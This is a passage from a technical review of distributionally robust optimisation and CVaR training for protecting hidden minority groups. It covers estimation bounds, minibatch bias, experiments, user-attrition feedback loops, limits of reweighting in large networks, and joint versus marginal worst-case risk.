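
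The proof also shows that the slow convergence comes from bias. The sample estimate of the worst-case risk stays close to its mean, but that mean can be well below the true worst-case risk. The dual formula contains the k*-norm of the excess losses, and this norm is too small when the sample lacks the rarest large losses. For k* above 2, the bias can be as large as a constant multiple of n^(−1/k*).

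### One fixed distribution behaves better

Duchi and Namkoong also prove that, under regularity conditions, the error in the fitted parameters shrinks like 1/√n, even for balls with k below 2. If θ̂ minimises the sample worst-case risk and θ* minimises the true worst-case risk, then √n(θ̂ − θ*) converges to a normal distribution. The conditions include a unique θ*, finite moments of order 2k* for the loss, and a dual objective that is smooth and strictly curved around its minimum.

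This is compatible with a lower bound of n^(−1/5) because the two results let different things vary. The minimax bound uses the hardest distribution for each sample size, so the distribution changes with n. The high-loss event has a probability of 1/4,000 at n = 1,000 and one in four million at n = 1,000,000, so at either size it usually doesn't appear in the sample. The normal limit holds the distribution fixed as n grows, so any event with positive probability eventually appears often enough for its frequency to be easy to estimate.

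Duchi and Namkoong show how to turn the normal limit into confidence regions for θ*, but the theorem gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good. If a damaging event occurs once in a million cases, a dataset of 100,000 will usually contain no example of it. The estimated standard error may then be much too small, and nothing in the dataset would reveal the problem.

As stated, the theorem does not cover the CVaR itself. It assumes that the multiplier on the divergence limit is positive and that the objective curves in that multiplier, whereas the CVaR formula needs no such multiplier. For a fixed model, however, there is a simple direct argument. If only one threshold η minimises the CVaR formula, small errors in η have almost no effect on the result. The sample CVaR then behaves like η plus the average excess divided by α, and for large n its standard error is approximately

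SD[(Z − η)₊]/(α√n).

If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.0013, compared with 0.044 in the two-population example. The worst 5% of losses lie between 0.95 and 1, so their average hardly varies from sample to sample. The minimax figure applies to a harder population, in which a tiny change in probability decides whether the worst group contains cases with no loss. A modeller who can examine the upper tail, and has reason to think that it contains no hidden jumps, can expect an error closer to 0.0013.

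### Many candidate models

A bound for one fixed model does not automatically apply to a model chosen for doing well on the sample, because with enough candidates, some will do well by luck. Duchi and Namkoong handle this with a finite list of models, chosen so that every candidate has nearly the same loss as some model on the list on every example. If two models' losses never differ by more than ε, their worst-case risks also differ by at most ε, because a worst-case risk is a weighted average of losses with weights that average 1. So it is enough to control the error for every model on the list.

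If all the sample risks are within ε of the true ones, the model with the lowest sample risk has a true risk at most 2ε above the minimum. The error grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For d bounded parameters and a loss that changes at a limited rate as they vary, this multiplies the error by roughly √d. The lower bounds do not include d, and Duchi and Namkoong left the correct dependence on dimension open. They also left open whether sharper measures of model complexity could replace the list and whether similar finite-sample bounds hold for unbounded losses.

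Later work has partly answered this for the CVaR. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) describe two bounds, neither of which they consider easy to use in practice. Lee and colleagues (2020) bound a family of risk measures that includes the CVaR, using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Curi and colleagues combine Brown's inequality with covering numbers, which count the models needed to approximate every model in the class.

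*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* takes a different approach. A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a predictor that draws its model at random from a learned distribution. The complexity term K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and one fixed before anyone saw the data, plus a logarithmic term. For losses between 0 and 1, the main part of the error is of order

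√(sample CVaR × K/(αn)).

This is the population CVaR, so the guarantee covers latent groups, and the error is smaller when the sample CVaR is small. The two-valued loss confirms this form. When the probability p is below α, a change of one standard deviation in the count changes the CVaR by about √(M × CVaR/(αn)), which is largest when the CVaR is M.

The gain is visible only for fairly accurate models. For a single model fixed in advance, the divergence in K is zero. With n = 10,000, α = 0.05 and 95% confidence as before, such a model has a sample CVaR of 0.02 if it makes 10 errors, and the PAC-Bayesian bound is about 0.13, compared with 0.22 from Brown's inequality. At 200 errors, the PAC-Bayesian bound is 0.71, worse than Brown's 0.60. For a trained model, the divergence from the prior distribution raises the bound further. The method also handles some unbounded losses, provided their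 tails fall at least exponentially fast.

For heavier tails, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* assumes only that the loss has a finite moment of order 1 + λ. Ignoring logarithms, its upper and lower bounds on the excess CVaR agree at

(1/α) × m^(1/(1+λ)) × (d/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where m limits that moment and d measures the size of the model class. The setting is data in time order whose dependence fades quickly, which reduces the effective sample size by a further factor of log n. Heavy tails can thus make even the CVaR slow to learn. With λ = 0.5, the rate is n^(−1/3), the same as for bounded losses in a ball with k = 1.5.

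The factor of 1/α is larger than the earlier 1/√α, but the two results are consistent. With λ = 1, m limits the average squared loss over the whole population. A loss of M that affects a share α of cases has an average square of αM², and substituting this for m gives M√(d/(αn)). The extra factor matters when losses can be so large that bounding their average square does not bound the losses themselves.

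Most of the PAC-Bayesian bounds that Atbir and colleagues developed in 2025 do not concern latent groups. Their main theorem assumes a known partition of the data, with every group present in the sample, and applies the CVaR to the groups' risks. If each group's reference weight is its share of the sample, the error in the version for a single trained model is of order √(G × K/(αn)), where G is the number of groups and K is again complexity. In their experiments, the groups were the classes of four imbalanced datasets. There were few enough groups for the bound to be informative, and it was the smallest of those compared when α was 0.3 or lower. The bound is useless if every case forms its own group, because G then equals n.

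Atbir and colleagues give another theorem for that situation, with an error of order √(K/n)/α. It needs no group labels, but it compares the sample CVaR with the average CVaR of fresh samples of the same size. Because that average is at or below the population CVaR, the theorem does not by itself guarantee performance on the worst latent group. A modeller would also have to bound how far the average falls below the population CVaR. This gap was 0.017 in the two-valued example with 10,000 cases.

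## Training models on their largest losses

ERM usually uses gradient descent. This method calculates how each case's loss would respond to a slight change in the parameters, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Training for the CVaR differs only in which gradients it averages.

### One training step

With n training cases, each step has four parts:

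1. Compute every case's loss under the current model.
2. Sort the losses and find the threshold η that cuts off the largest share α.
3. Give weight 1/(αn) to each case above the threshold and 0 to each case below it. A case at the threshold gets whatever weight remains.
4. Average the gradients with these weights and move the parameters against the result.

The weights depend on the model, but the fourth part can treat them as constants because a tiny change in the parameters alters the losses without changing the membership of the worst group, unless there are ties at the threshold.

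In the earlier noise-free regression, suppose α = 0.15 and training starts from the ERM slope of 1. Majority losses are all zero, so the worst 15% is exactly the minority. Its average loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of slope, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the slope to 0.95. As the slope falls further, majority cases with large X enter the worst 15%, and their gradients push the slope back up. Direct calculation shows that the opposing gradients cancel at a slope of about 0.37. By then, the minority's average loss has dropped from 1 to 0.69, while the majority's has risen from 0 to 0.32. A modeller who knew the groups would lower the slope to 0, where both have an average loss of 0.5. CVaR training stops earlier because 43% of the worst 15% now comes from the majority.

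### Why small batches understate the CVaR

Computing every loss before every step is slow on a large dataset. ERM can use a small random batch at each step instead, because the batch's average gradient equals the full average gradient in expectation. The same sampling gives a biased estimate for the CVaR.

For example, the worst 5% of a batch of one case is the case itself, so the batch's CVaR is that case's loss, and training on such batches is ERM. Larger batches gradually reduce the problem. In the earlier two-valued example, 5% of cases have a loss of 1 and α = 0.05, so the true CVaR is 1. The CVaR of a batch of 20 is its largest loss, which is 0 in the 36% of batches that contain no case with a loss of 1. The batch CVaR therefore averages 0.64 for batches of 20, compared with 0.88 for batches of 200 and 0.96 for batches of 2,000.

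Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the shortfall for a batch of size n is at most of order B/√(αn), where B is the largest possible loss. Two-valued losses like these can have a shortfall of that order. If the losses have no jumps in their upper tail, the shortfall shrinks much faster, like 1/n. For losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, a batch of 20 gives 0.952 on average, while the true value is 0.975.

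To avoid the bias, one can treat η as a parameter and minimise the joint formula over both θ and η. That formula is an ordinary average, so even a single case gives an unbiased gradient. However, it multiplies the gradient of every case whose loss is above η by 1/α. While η is still too low, this can apply to most of the data, which makes the updates very noisy.

Levy and colleagues remove almost all of the bias with a multilevel estimator. It starts with the gradient from a small batch and adds a random correction. Half the time the correction uses a batch twice as large, a quarter of the time one four times as large, and so on up to a limit. The correction is the gradient from the larger batch minus the average of the gradients from its two halves, and this difference is divided by the probability of picking that batch size. On average, the correction equals the difference between the expected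 gradients of the largest and smallest batches. With a smallest batch of 10 and a largest of 10,240, a step uses 110 cases on average but has the same expected gradient as a batch of 10,240.

Their main theorem gives the number of gradients of individual cases an algorithm must compute to come within ε of the lowest CVaR. It assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and changes at a limited rate, and that the parameters lie in a bounded region. The table omits constants and logarithms, so its last column is useful only for comparing methods.

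| Method | Gradients needed | For N = 1,000,000 cases, α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All the data at every step | N/ε² | 10 billion |
| Learning η along with the model | 1/(α²ε²) | 4 million |
| Multilevel estimator | 1/(αε²) | 200,000 |
| ERM, for comparison | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The number of gradient evaluations the multilevel method needs does not depend on the size of the dataset or the number of parameters. A matching lower bound shows that no method that learns about the data by sampling cases can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor 1/α arises for the same reason as the one in the sample sizes. Plain batches achieve the same bound under additional smoothness conditions. For a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, Levy and colleagues' best guarantee is of order ρ/ε³, and the known lower bound is ρ/ε².

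Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features that pretrained networks extracted from images of digits and from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The multilevel estimator converged more slowly than plain batches because its corrections were so variable. With batches of between 50 and 5,000, training on ImageNet took 27 to 36 times less computation than using all the data at every step. The batch CVaR was as far below the true value as the theory predicts, but this bias did little harm once batches had more than about 10 cases, because the models that minimised the two quantities were very similar. An average of batch CVaRs logged during training can therefore guide the search for a good model, but it is not a safe estimate of that model's worst-case risk.

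### Early experiments with small models

Duchi and Namkoong tested robust training on a mixture of 60,000 handwritten and typewritten digits, without giving the classifier information about which images were typewritten. They first trained a small neural network in the ordinary way, then fitted a linear classifier to its 4,509 output features, either by ERM or by minimising the worst-case risk over a chi-squared ball with ρ = 50. This ball contains every group with a share of at least 1/101, or about 1%, according to the formula for the smallest ball that covers a given minimum fraction.

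| Typewritten share of training data | Typewritten error, ERM | Typewritten error, robust | Error on typewritten 9s, ERM | Error on typewritten 9s, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.4% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. In relative terms, the error fell by 71% when 10% of the training images were typewritten, but by only 14% when 1% were. One likely reason is that reweighting 600 typewritten images cannot add fonts missing from them. The error rose for a few digits, including typewritten 6s, where it went from 35.63% to 38.39% with no typewritten training images.

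Their second image task was to recognise 120 breeds of dog, using 12,000 training photographs. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five guesses. On its own hardest breed, the robust model had an accuracy of 0.17, while ERM had 0.03 on its own. But overall accuracy was also higher for the robust model, at 0.38 compared with 0.28 for ERM, which makes the result difficult to read as a gain for neglected groups. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that robust training acted as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another possibility is that giving weight to large losses corrected an imbalance in the training examples, because they trained a separate classifier to tell each breed from the other 119, and under 1% of each classifier's examples were positive.

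As the theory predicts, the robust models in a regression on violent crime in US communities had similar or slightly higher median errors than models with standard regularisation, but much smaller errors in the tail.

These experiments used divergence balls, so they are only indirect evidence about the CVaR. Levy and colleagues repeated the digit task with 600 typewritten images and included the CVaR among their objectives. Compared with a well-tuned ERM model, robust training reduced the loss on the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, depending on the objective, but improved its accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst categories rose by about four points and average accuracy fell by about one. The loss was the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and robust training mostly made wrong predictions less confident rather than correct.

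### Choosing the robustness level

Duchi and Namkoong consider the right choice of ρ and k an open question and offer two heuristics, which could also be used to set α.

The first method sorts the training data by label and cuts it into five equal groups, from the highest labels to the lowest. It sets aside 20% of each group, trains a model on the rest at each candidate setting, and scores each model by its highest loss on the five held-out sets. In simulations, this improved the minority's loss with little harm to the average loss, though it was somewhat conservative when there was a continuum of groups.

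The heuristic can fail completely when the hidden group has the same distribution of labels as everyone else. In the noise-free regression, Y = |X| has the same distribution in the minority and the majority, so each of the five groups is 15% minority. Among cases with label y, the average loss at a slope θ between 0 and 1 is y(1 − 0.7θ), which is lowest at θ = 1 for every y. The heuristic would therefore select the setting closest to ERM.

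The second heuristic picks the setting that performs best on a small extra dataset from a group known to do worse than average. Duchi and Namkoong simulated groups indexed by a number G between 0 and 1, with groups near 0 rare. Tuning on 100 cases from G = 0.5 produced a model that also did well at G = 0, which never appeared in the 1,000 training cases. The coefficients in that simulation changed steadily with G, so a model that moved towards the intermediate group also moved towards the rare one. A real hidden group might differ from the majority in another direction. Neither heuristic adds to the formal guarantee that comes with the chosen α or ball.

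### When poorly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues model the feedback loop described earlier with a simple rule. If group k has λₖ users and risk Rₖ, its expected number of users in the next round is

λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where ν is the fraction of users who return, which falls as the risk rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

They use this rule to show that ERM can turn a fair model into an unfair one. Suppose that two equal groups have values of −1 and 1, the model is a single number θ, the loss is squared error, and ν(R) = e^(−R). ERM gives θ = 0, so both groups have a risk of 1, and 37% of each group returns. Now suppose that by chance one group has λ + ε users and the other has λ − ε. The average moves towards the larger group's value by ε/λ, which lowers that group's risk by about 2ε/λ and raises the other's by the same amount. In the next round, the larger group's excess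 over λ is about ε/e from the extra users who return, plus 2ε/e from the change in retention. This adds up to 1.10ε, so the excess grows by 10% a round. With absolute error the balance is even less stable, because ERM sets θ to the larger group's value as soon as one group is ahead, and no retention function can prevent this.

Robust training weakens the loop by limiting the risk of any group above the minimum size. In the simulation where ERM eventually lost almost all of one group's users, most ERM runs quickly got worse for the minority after about 300 rounds, while the robust classifier's accuracy stayed at about 0.8. Hashimoto and colleagues trained the robust classifier by fixing η and minimising the average squared excess of the loss above η, which is the chi-squared version of the dual formula.

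Their stability result says when a group that starts above the minimum fraction α will remain above it. Let s be the group's share of newcomers, and let νₘₐₓ be an upper limit on any group's retention. The result requires s to exceed α, the total number of users to stay below the number of newcomers divided by 1 − νₘₐₓ, and the group's own retention to be at least

1 − (1 − νₘₐₓ) × s/α.

With νₘₐₓ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the group must keep at least 80% of its users each round. If s is barely above α, it must keep almost 90%, nearly as many as the best-served group could keep. A low enough worst-case risk would ensure this, but the minimum risk may still be too high. To check the condition, the operator would also need to know the retention function and who the newcomers are. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

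They also tested the idea with people. Using 366,361 tweets, they built ten autocomplete systems by training simple next-word predictors on five mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English, once with ERM and once with robust training. A thousand paid participants each used one of the systems to copy ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would continue to use it. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

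The survey measured only one round, and Hashimoto and colleagues simulated long-run user numbers from its answers. Participants stood in for speakers of a dialect by copying tweets written in it, whether or not they spoke it. The result still shows that a lower training loss on a group can matter to people, though loss only loosely matches what they value. Comments suggested that participants valued help with slang more than help with common words. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, admissions or criminal justice, where the group with the highest losses may not be the one that has suffered discrimination.

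### Why the effect can vanish in large networks

The models in these experiments were too simple to fit their training data perfectly. Large neural networks often can, and then the CVaR has the same problem as group DRO on perfectly fitted images. If no training loss is above 0.001, the CVaR on the training set is at most 0.001 for every α, so ERM has in effect already solved the robust problem on that set. The hidden group's high risk appears only on new cases, so it can't be found by reweighting the training losses.

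ERM and group DRO can differ even when training loss is near zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, both methods classified every training image correctly, but worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM.

Besides early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, between 1,000 and 10,000 times stronger than usual. The penalty made some errors unavoidable, and the training objective determined which groups they fell on. ERM sacrificed accuracy on the rare groups, and its worst-group test accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on the celebrity faces. Group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%. The strong penalty did not help a language model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on that task to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

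Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why weights can lose their influence. They consider any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training cases and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, such as CVaR training or group DRO. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more parameters than cases. Each case's gradient is a multiple of its own covariate vector, so every update is a combination of the training cases' covariate vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, only one model reachable from a given starting point fits every case exactly. The weights affect the path and speed of training, but any method whose training error goes to zero ends at that model.

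Suppose two training cases have covariates (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and labels 1 and 2, and all parameters start at zero. However the cases are weighted, training that fits both ends with parameters (1, 2, 0). The third parameter stays at zero because neither case has a gradient in that direction. Reweighting therefore doesn't help a hidden group whose labels depend on the third covariate.

This first theorem applies to CVaR training whenever the CVaR goes to zero, since the mean loss is never larger than the CVaR. Zhai and colleagues extend it to very wide networks with squared error and to linear classifiers with the logistic loss, but they assume that no case's weight shrinks to zero. CVaR training gives zero weight to every case whose loss is below the threshold, so these extensions do not directly apply to it. A further theorem for wide networks drops that assumption but adds a penalty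 on how far the parameters move from their starting values. If the training error still ends below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by an amount of order √ε. The predictions therefore stay close to ERM's when the penalty is too weak to damage the fit to the training data.

These results apply to training that continues indefinitely, in networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Networks used in practice are narrower and train for a limited time, which may be why group DRO kept some advantage on Waterbirds. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but cite earlier studies in which robust methods with early stopping brought no significant improvement in real applications.

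They discuss three remedies. The first is to pretrain on a large dataset, which changes the starting point, or to add data, which changes the training cases. Both affect the final classifier. The second is to adjust the loss so that small groups get a wider margin between right and wrong answers. This can also work, but the modeller has to know the groups. The third is to replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as predictions become more confident, so that the final classifier depends on the weights. That result is for linear classifiers and again needs weights that stay positive. For unlabelled groups, it is probably most practical to start from pretrained features and train only a small part of the model, as Levy and colleagues did with linear classifiers.

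### Recent models and hidden groups

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 indicate that newer models have not removed the problem. *CIFA* (2026), a paper on a method for finding hidden subgroups in face analysis, reports results for an older image network, ResNet-50, and a newer one, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On one dataset, the transformer was right 93.67% of the time overall and 74.19% in the worst subgroup, compared with 92.34% and 65.91% for ResNet-50. On another dataset, both models had gaps of more than 21 points between overall and worst-subgroup accuracy. Taking the lowest of many subgroup scores exaggerates such gaps if the subgroups are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large unless the subgroups are tiny.

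Pretrained models now exist for tables of data, such as a lender's records. One of them, TabPFN, is a network that predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled examples supplied as context. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated four groups, two that each made up 45% of the training data and two that each made up 5%. When all four were equally common at test time, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% over the groups and was about 31% in the worst one. The cause was visible in the model's attention, the weight it places on each example in the context. For a typical majority case, 97% of the attention went to examples from the same group, compared with 23% for a typical minority case.

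Kim and colleagues' remedy retrains 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, and leaves the rest fixed. It computes losses on cases held out from the context, so the model can't reduce them by looking up the answer. One version estimates the groups by clustering the model's internal representations within each class, then applies group DRO to the clusters. In the simulation, this raised the minority's own-group attention to 56% and lowered the majority's to 64%. Kim and colleagues report that, on average across five benchmark datasets, worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than with the original model or the other label-free methods they compared, and accuracy averaged over the groups was competitive.

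These gains do not come with the minimum-size guarantee. Group DRO on estimated groups protects mixtures of the clusters it found, so the model can still do badly on a hidden group spread thinly over several clusters. Other recent work relies on some group labels. *ProME* (2026) infers groups during training, but then needs group labels for part of the data to fit a group-balanced classifier on the frozen features. Even correct labels may not be enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group in the celebrity-face data between training and testing. A competing method that had scored slightly higher than the paper's own on the original data then lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy.

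## Why allowing labels to shift is too pessimistic

CVaR training ranks individual cases by their loss, so it minimises the joint worst-case risk. A case can have a large loss because the model does badly for everyone with those covariates, or because its label was unlikely. The joint risk does not distinguish between the two. The marginal worst-case risk averages the loss over labels for each set of covariates before ranking, so a case does not rank higher just because its own label was unlikely.

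### The two risks side by side

Let Z be a fixed model's loss on one case and let m(X) = E[Z | X] be its conditional risk. The earlier formula gives

joint risk = min over η of { η + E[(Z − η)₊]/α },

marginal risk = min over η of { η + E[(m(X) − η)₊]/α }.

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The excess over η is a convex function of the loss, so at every covariate value

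E[(Z − η)₊ | X] ≥ (m(X) − η)₊.

Averaging over X shows that the first bracket is at least as large as the second for every η. Its minimum over η is therefore also at least as large, so the joint risk is never below the marginal risk.

The same argument shows that recording more covariates can raise the marginal risk but never lower it, because the conditional risk given a few covariates is an average of the conditional risks given more of them. The marginal risk equals the average risk when no covariates are recorded, and the joint risk when the covariates determine the label. A marginal guarantee therefore depends on which covariates are recorded.

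The joint and marginal risks can be equal even when labels are noisy, although Duchi and colleagues state that the joint risk is strictly larger unless the covariates determine the label. Suppose the covariates identify 30% of cases whose losses are 0.9 or 1.0 with equal probability, while all other losses are 0 or 0.1. At α = 0.3, both risks are 0.95. The joint risk is larger only when noise changes which cases fall in the worst group.

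### Labels flipped at random

Suppose the covariates determine a yes-or-no label, but 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. The best possible classifier predicts the unflipped label and is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the covariates. The table compares this classifier at α = 0.1 with one that gives the opposite answer for one hidden tenth of the population and one that gives the opposite answer for everybody.

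| Classifier | Average error | Marginal worst-case error | Joint worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Opposite answer for a hidden tenth | 18% | 90% | 100% |
| Opposite answer for everybody | 90% | 90% | 100% |

For the best classifier, the joint worst group is the people with flipped labels, like the tails in the earlier coin-toss example. Duchi and colleagues relate this to gerrymandering, because the groups are chosen by observed loss, which may be high by chance, rather than by expected loss. The joint figure of 100% is a correct bound for all three classifiers, but it gives no reason to prefer the first. The marginal risk reveals the second classifier's failure but does not distinguish the second from the third.

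### With zero-one loss, the joint risk repeats the average

The ties in the last column are part of a general result. When the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the earlier formula for a two-valued loss gives, for an average error of e,

joint risk = min(e/α, 1).

The joint risk never decreases as the average error e rises, so it cannot rank two classifiers in the opposite order to their average error. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) conclude that a deterministic classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. If the lowest achievable error is below α, the same classifiers minimise both average error and CVaR.

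When labels are noisy, the marginal risk can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from their average error. Suppose that one classifier is wrong on 5% of all cases, each with a certain label, and another predicts the less likely label on 30% of all cases, each with odds of 60 to 40. The first adds 5 percentage points to the lowest possible average error and the second adds 6. But at α = 0.05 the first has a marginal worst-case error of 100%, compared with 60% for the second.

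Selecting groups on covariates alone does not avoid this problem if the covariates determine every label, as Zhai and colleagues assume. The conditional risk of a non-random classifier is then 0 or 1, so the two worst-case risks both equal min(e/α, 1). Zero-one robustness is therefore meaningful only if the labels are noisy or the groups are restricted further, for example by the smoothness assumptions that Duchi and colleagues use for estimation.

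Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had proved the corresponding result for divergence balls. Since all errors have the same loss and the divergence is convex, giving them all the same weight uses up the least divergence. The worst-case error then depends on the classifier only through e. For the smallest chi-squared ball that covers every group of share α, a direct calculation gives

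e + √((1/α − 1) × e(1 − e)),

until e reaches α, where the worst-case error reaches 100% and stays there. At α = 0.1, average errors of 4% and 5% become 63% and 70%, compared with 40% and 50% under the CVaR.

Training rarely uses the zero-one loss, because it has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues therefore prove two further theorems about the smooth losses that replace it:

- The first assumes a differentiable divergence function, a model flexible enough to represent any function, and a standard loss such as the logistic loss. Some solution of the robust problem then predicts the most likely label at every covariate value, exactly as ERM would with unlimited data.
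- The second covers restricted models with a single numerical output. Any model at which robust training comes to rest is also a resting point for ERM with a steeper loss, one that responds more strongly to cases already fitted badly.

The CVaR illustrates the second theorem. At its final threshold η, robust training is the same as minimising the ordinary average of a different loss, (ℓ − η)₊/α. Hu and colleagues show that training with this steeper loss still aims for the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, under the mild condition that the new loss has a nonzero slope at the decision boundary. For the CVaR with logistic loss, this means η must be below ln 2, about 0.69.

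Robust training and ERM can still produce different classifiers in practice. A restricted model trained with a steeper loss can make its errors on different examples, which is how robust training could help with typewritten digits. The theorems show that such gains on a particular group do not come from a lower joint worst-case error than the most accurate classifier could achieve. The theorems matter less for regression, where the training loss is often also the loss used to evaluate the model.

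Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets using linear classifiers and a Kullback–Leibler ball. Robust training had a higher average error than ERM on all eight, so by their first theorem its joint worst-case error was no lower either. They suspect that outliers were the cause. Their remedy lets only the proportions of user-specified groups change. On the Adult census dataset, with the classes as groups, this cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The remedy has the same limitation as group DRO, which is that someone has to specify the groups.

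### Drawing a classifier at random

Zhai and colleagues avoided the zero-one result without extra assumptions about groups. Their predictor holds several classifiers and draws one at random for each prediction. Its loss on a case is then the probability of an error, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

In one example, five classifiers each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of the five are right on every case. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 100% at α = 0.1. Picking one of the five at random keeps the average error at 10%, but no case has more than a 20% chance of an error, so the CVaR falls to 20%. In general, randomising cannot raise the CVaR if the average error stays the same, because losses between 0 and 1 with average e have a CVaR of at most min(e/α, 1), and a non-random classifier with that average already reaches this bound.

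The example is less persuasive as a reason to randomise, because a majority vote among the same five classifiers would be right every time. Randomising is useful when no fixed way of combining the classifiers can remove every error.

Zhai and colleagues build such a predictor by training classifiers in sequence, each time increasing the weight of the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong. A linear programme then sets the probability of using each classifier to minimise the CVaR on validation data. If the training method can find a classifier with weighted error at most g for any weights, one version of the procedure brings the training CVaR within δ of g with on the order of log(1/α)/δ² classifiers. On one tabular and three image datasets, the random predictors had a much lower test CVaR than ERM when α was small and about the same when α was large. Training 30 classifiers took three to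 six times as long as ERM.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone could exploit a random decision by asking again, as when a rejected credit card applicant reapplies until the draw is favourable. They also observe that the improvement in the tail came from lower accuracy on the majority.

Their assumption of one true label per input is essential. In the label-flip example, suppose a randomised classifier gives the more likely label with probability r. Its loss is r on the 10% of cases with flipped labels and 1 − r on the rest. When r is at least 0.5, the joint risk at α = 0.1 is r, which is lowest at r = 0.5. The best randomised classifier by the joint criterion is therefore a fair coin, which raises the average error from 10% to 50%. The marginal risk is still lowest when the classifier always gives the more likely label (r = 1).

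### The noisy regression

The same effect occurs with a continuous loss in the earlier regression example when the majority's labels have standard normal noise. At a slope of 1, the minority's losses are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with an average of 1.0. The majority's conditional risk is 0.80 at every X, but its individual losses are often much larger or smaller. At α = 0.15, direct calculation gives the following:

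| Quantity at slope 1 | Value | Share of the worst group from the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's true average loss | 1.00 | – |
| Marginal worst-case risk | 1.16 | 60% |
| Joint worst-case risk | 1.89 | 25% |

The marginal worst group contains the minority cases whose expected loss exceeds 0.80. These cases have an average loss of 1.40 and make up 60% of the group. The rest are majority cases with an expected loss of 0.80, so the group's risk is 0.6 × 1.40 + 0.4 × 0.80, or about 1.16. This is above the minority's average because the group leaves out minority cases close to zero, which the model fits well.

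The joint worst group contains every case with a loss above about 1.50. Three quarters of them are majority cases with unlucky noise, and the resulting bound is nearly twice the minority's true loss.

The choice of criterion also changes the fitted model. At this α, minimizing the joint risk gives a slope near 0.73, minimizing the marginal risk gives a slope near 0.38, and ERM gives 0.66. The joint solution therefore leaves the minority slightly worse off than ERM does, while the marginal solution lowers the minority's average loss from 0.83 under ERM to 0.69.

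Duchi and colleagues write that the noise level does not affect the marginal worst group in this example. This is true of the chance noise in individual labels, but the conditional risk still includes the average size of the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the majority's conditional risk at slope 1 would be 1.60, and about 80% of the marginal worst group would come from the majority. People whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict therefore still count as badly served, even after averaging over labels removes the effect of luck.

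### Wrong labels and trimmed losses

Joint robustness is sensitive both to this kind of noise, which exists in the world, and to outliers and recording errors, which exist only in the dataset. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, using a small neural network and 5,049 training cases. Training for the CVaR or over a chi-squared ball gave lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and in the worst of four demographic groups, and the accuracy jumped up and down during training.

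They then trained with ERM, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000 cases. On the remaining data, the robust methods were accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM was barely affected, but the robust methods again became much less accurate and much less stable. The deletion may also have removed hard but correctly labelled cases, so the flipping experiment is better evidence that wrong labels cause the problem.

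DORO stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation. It assumes that a fraction of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution, and it minimises the lowest worst-case risk obtainable by removing a share ε of the data. In each training batch, it

1. sorts the losses and discards the largest share ε,
2. computes the CVaR, or another robust risk, of the rest,
3. updates the model to reduce that figure.

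With the zero-one loss, the trimmed CVaR for an average error e is

min(max(e − ε, 0)/((1 − ε)α), 1).

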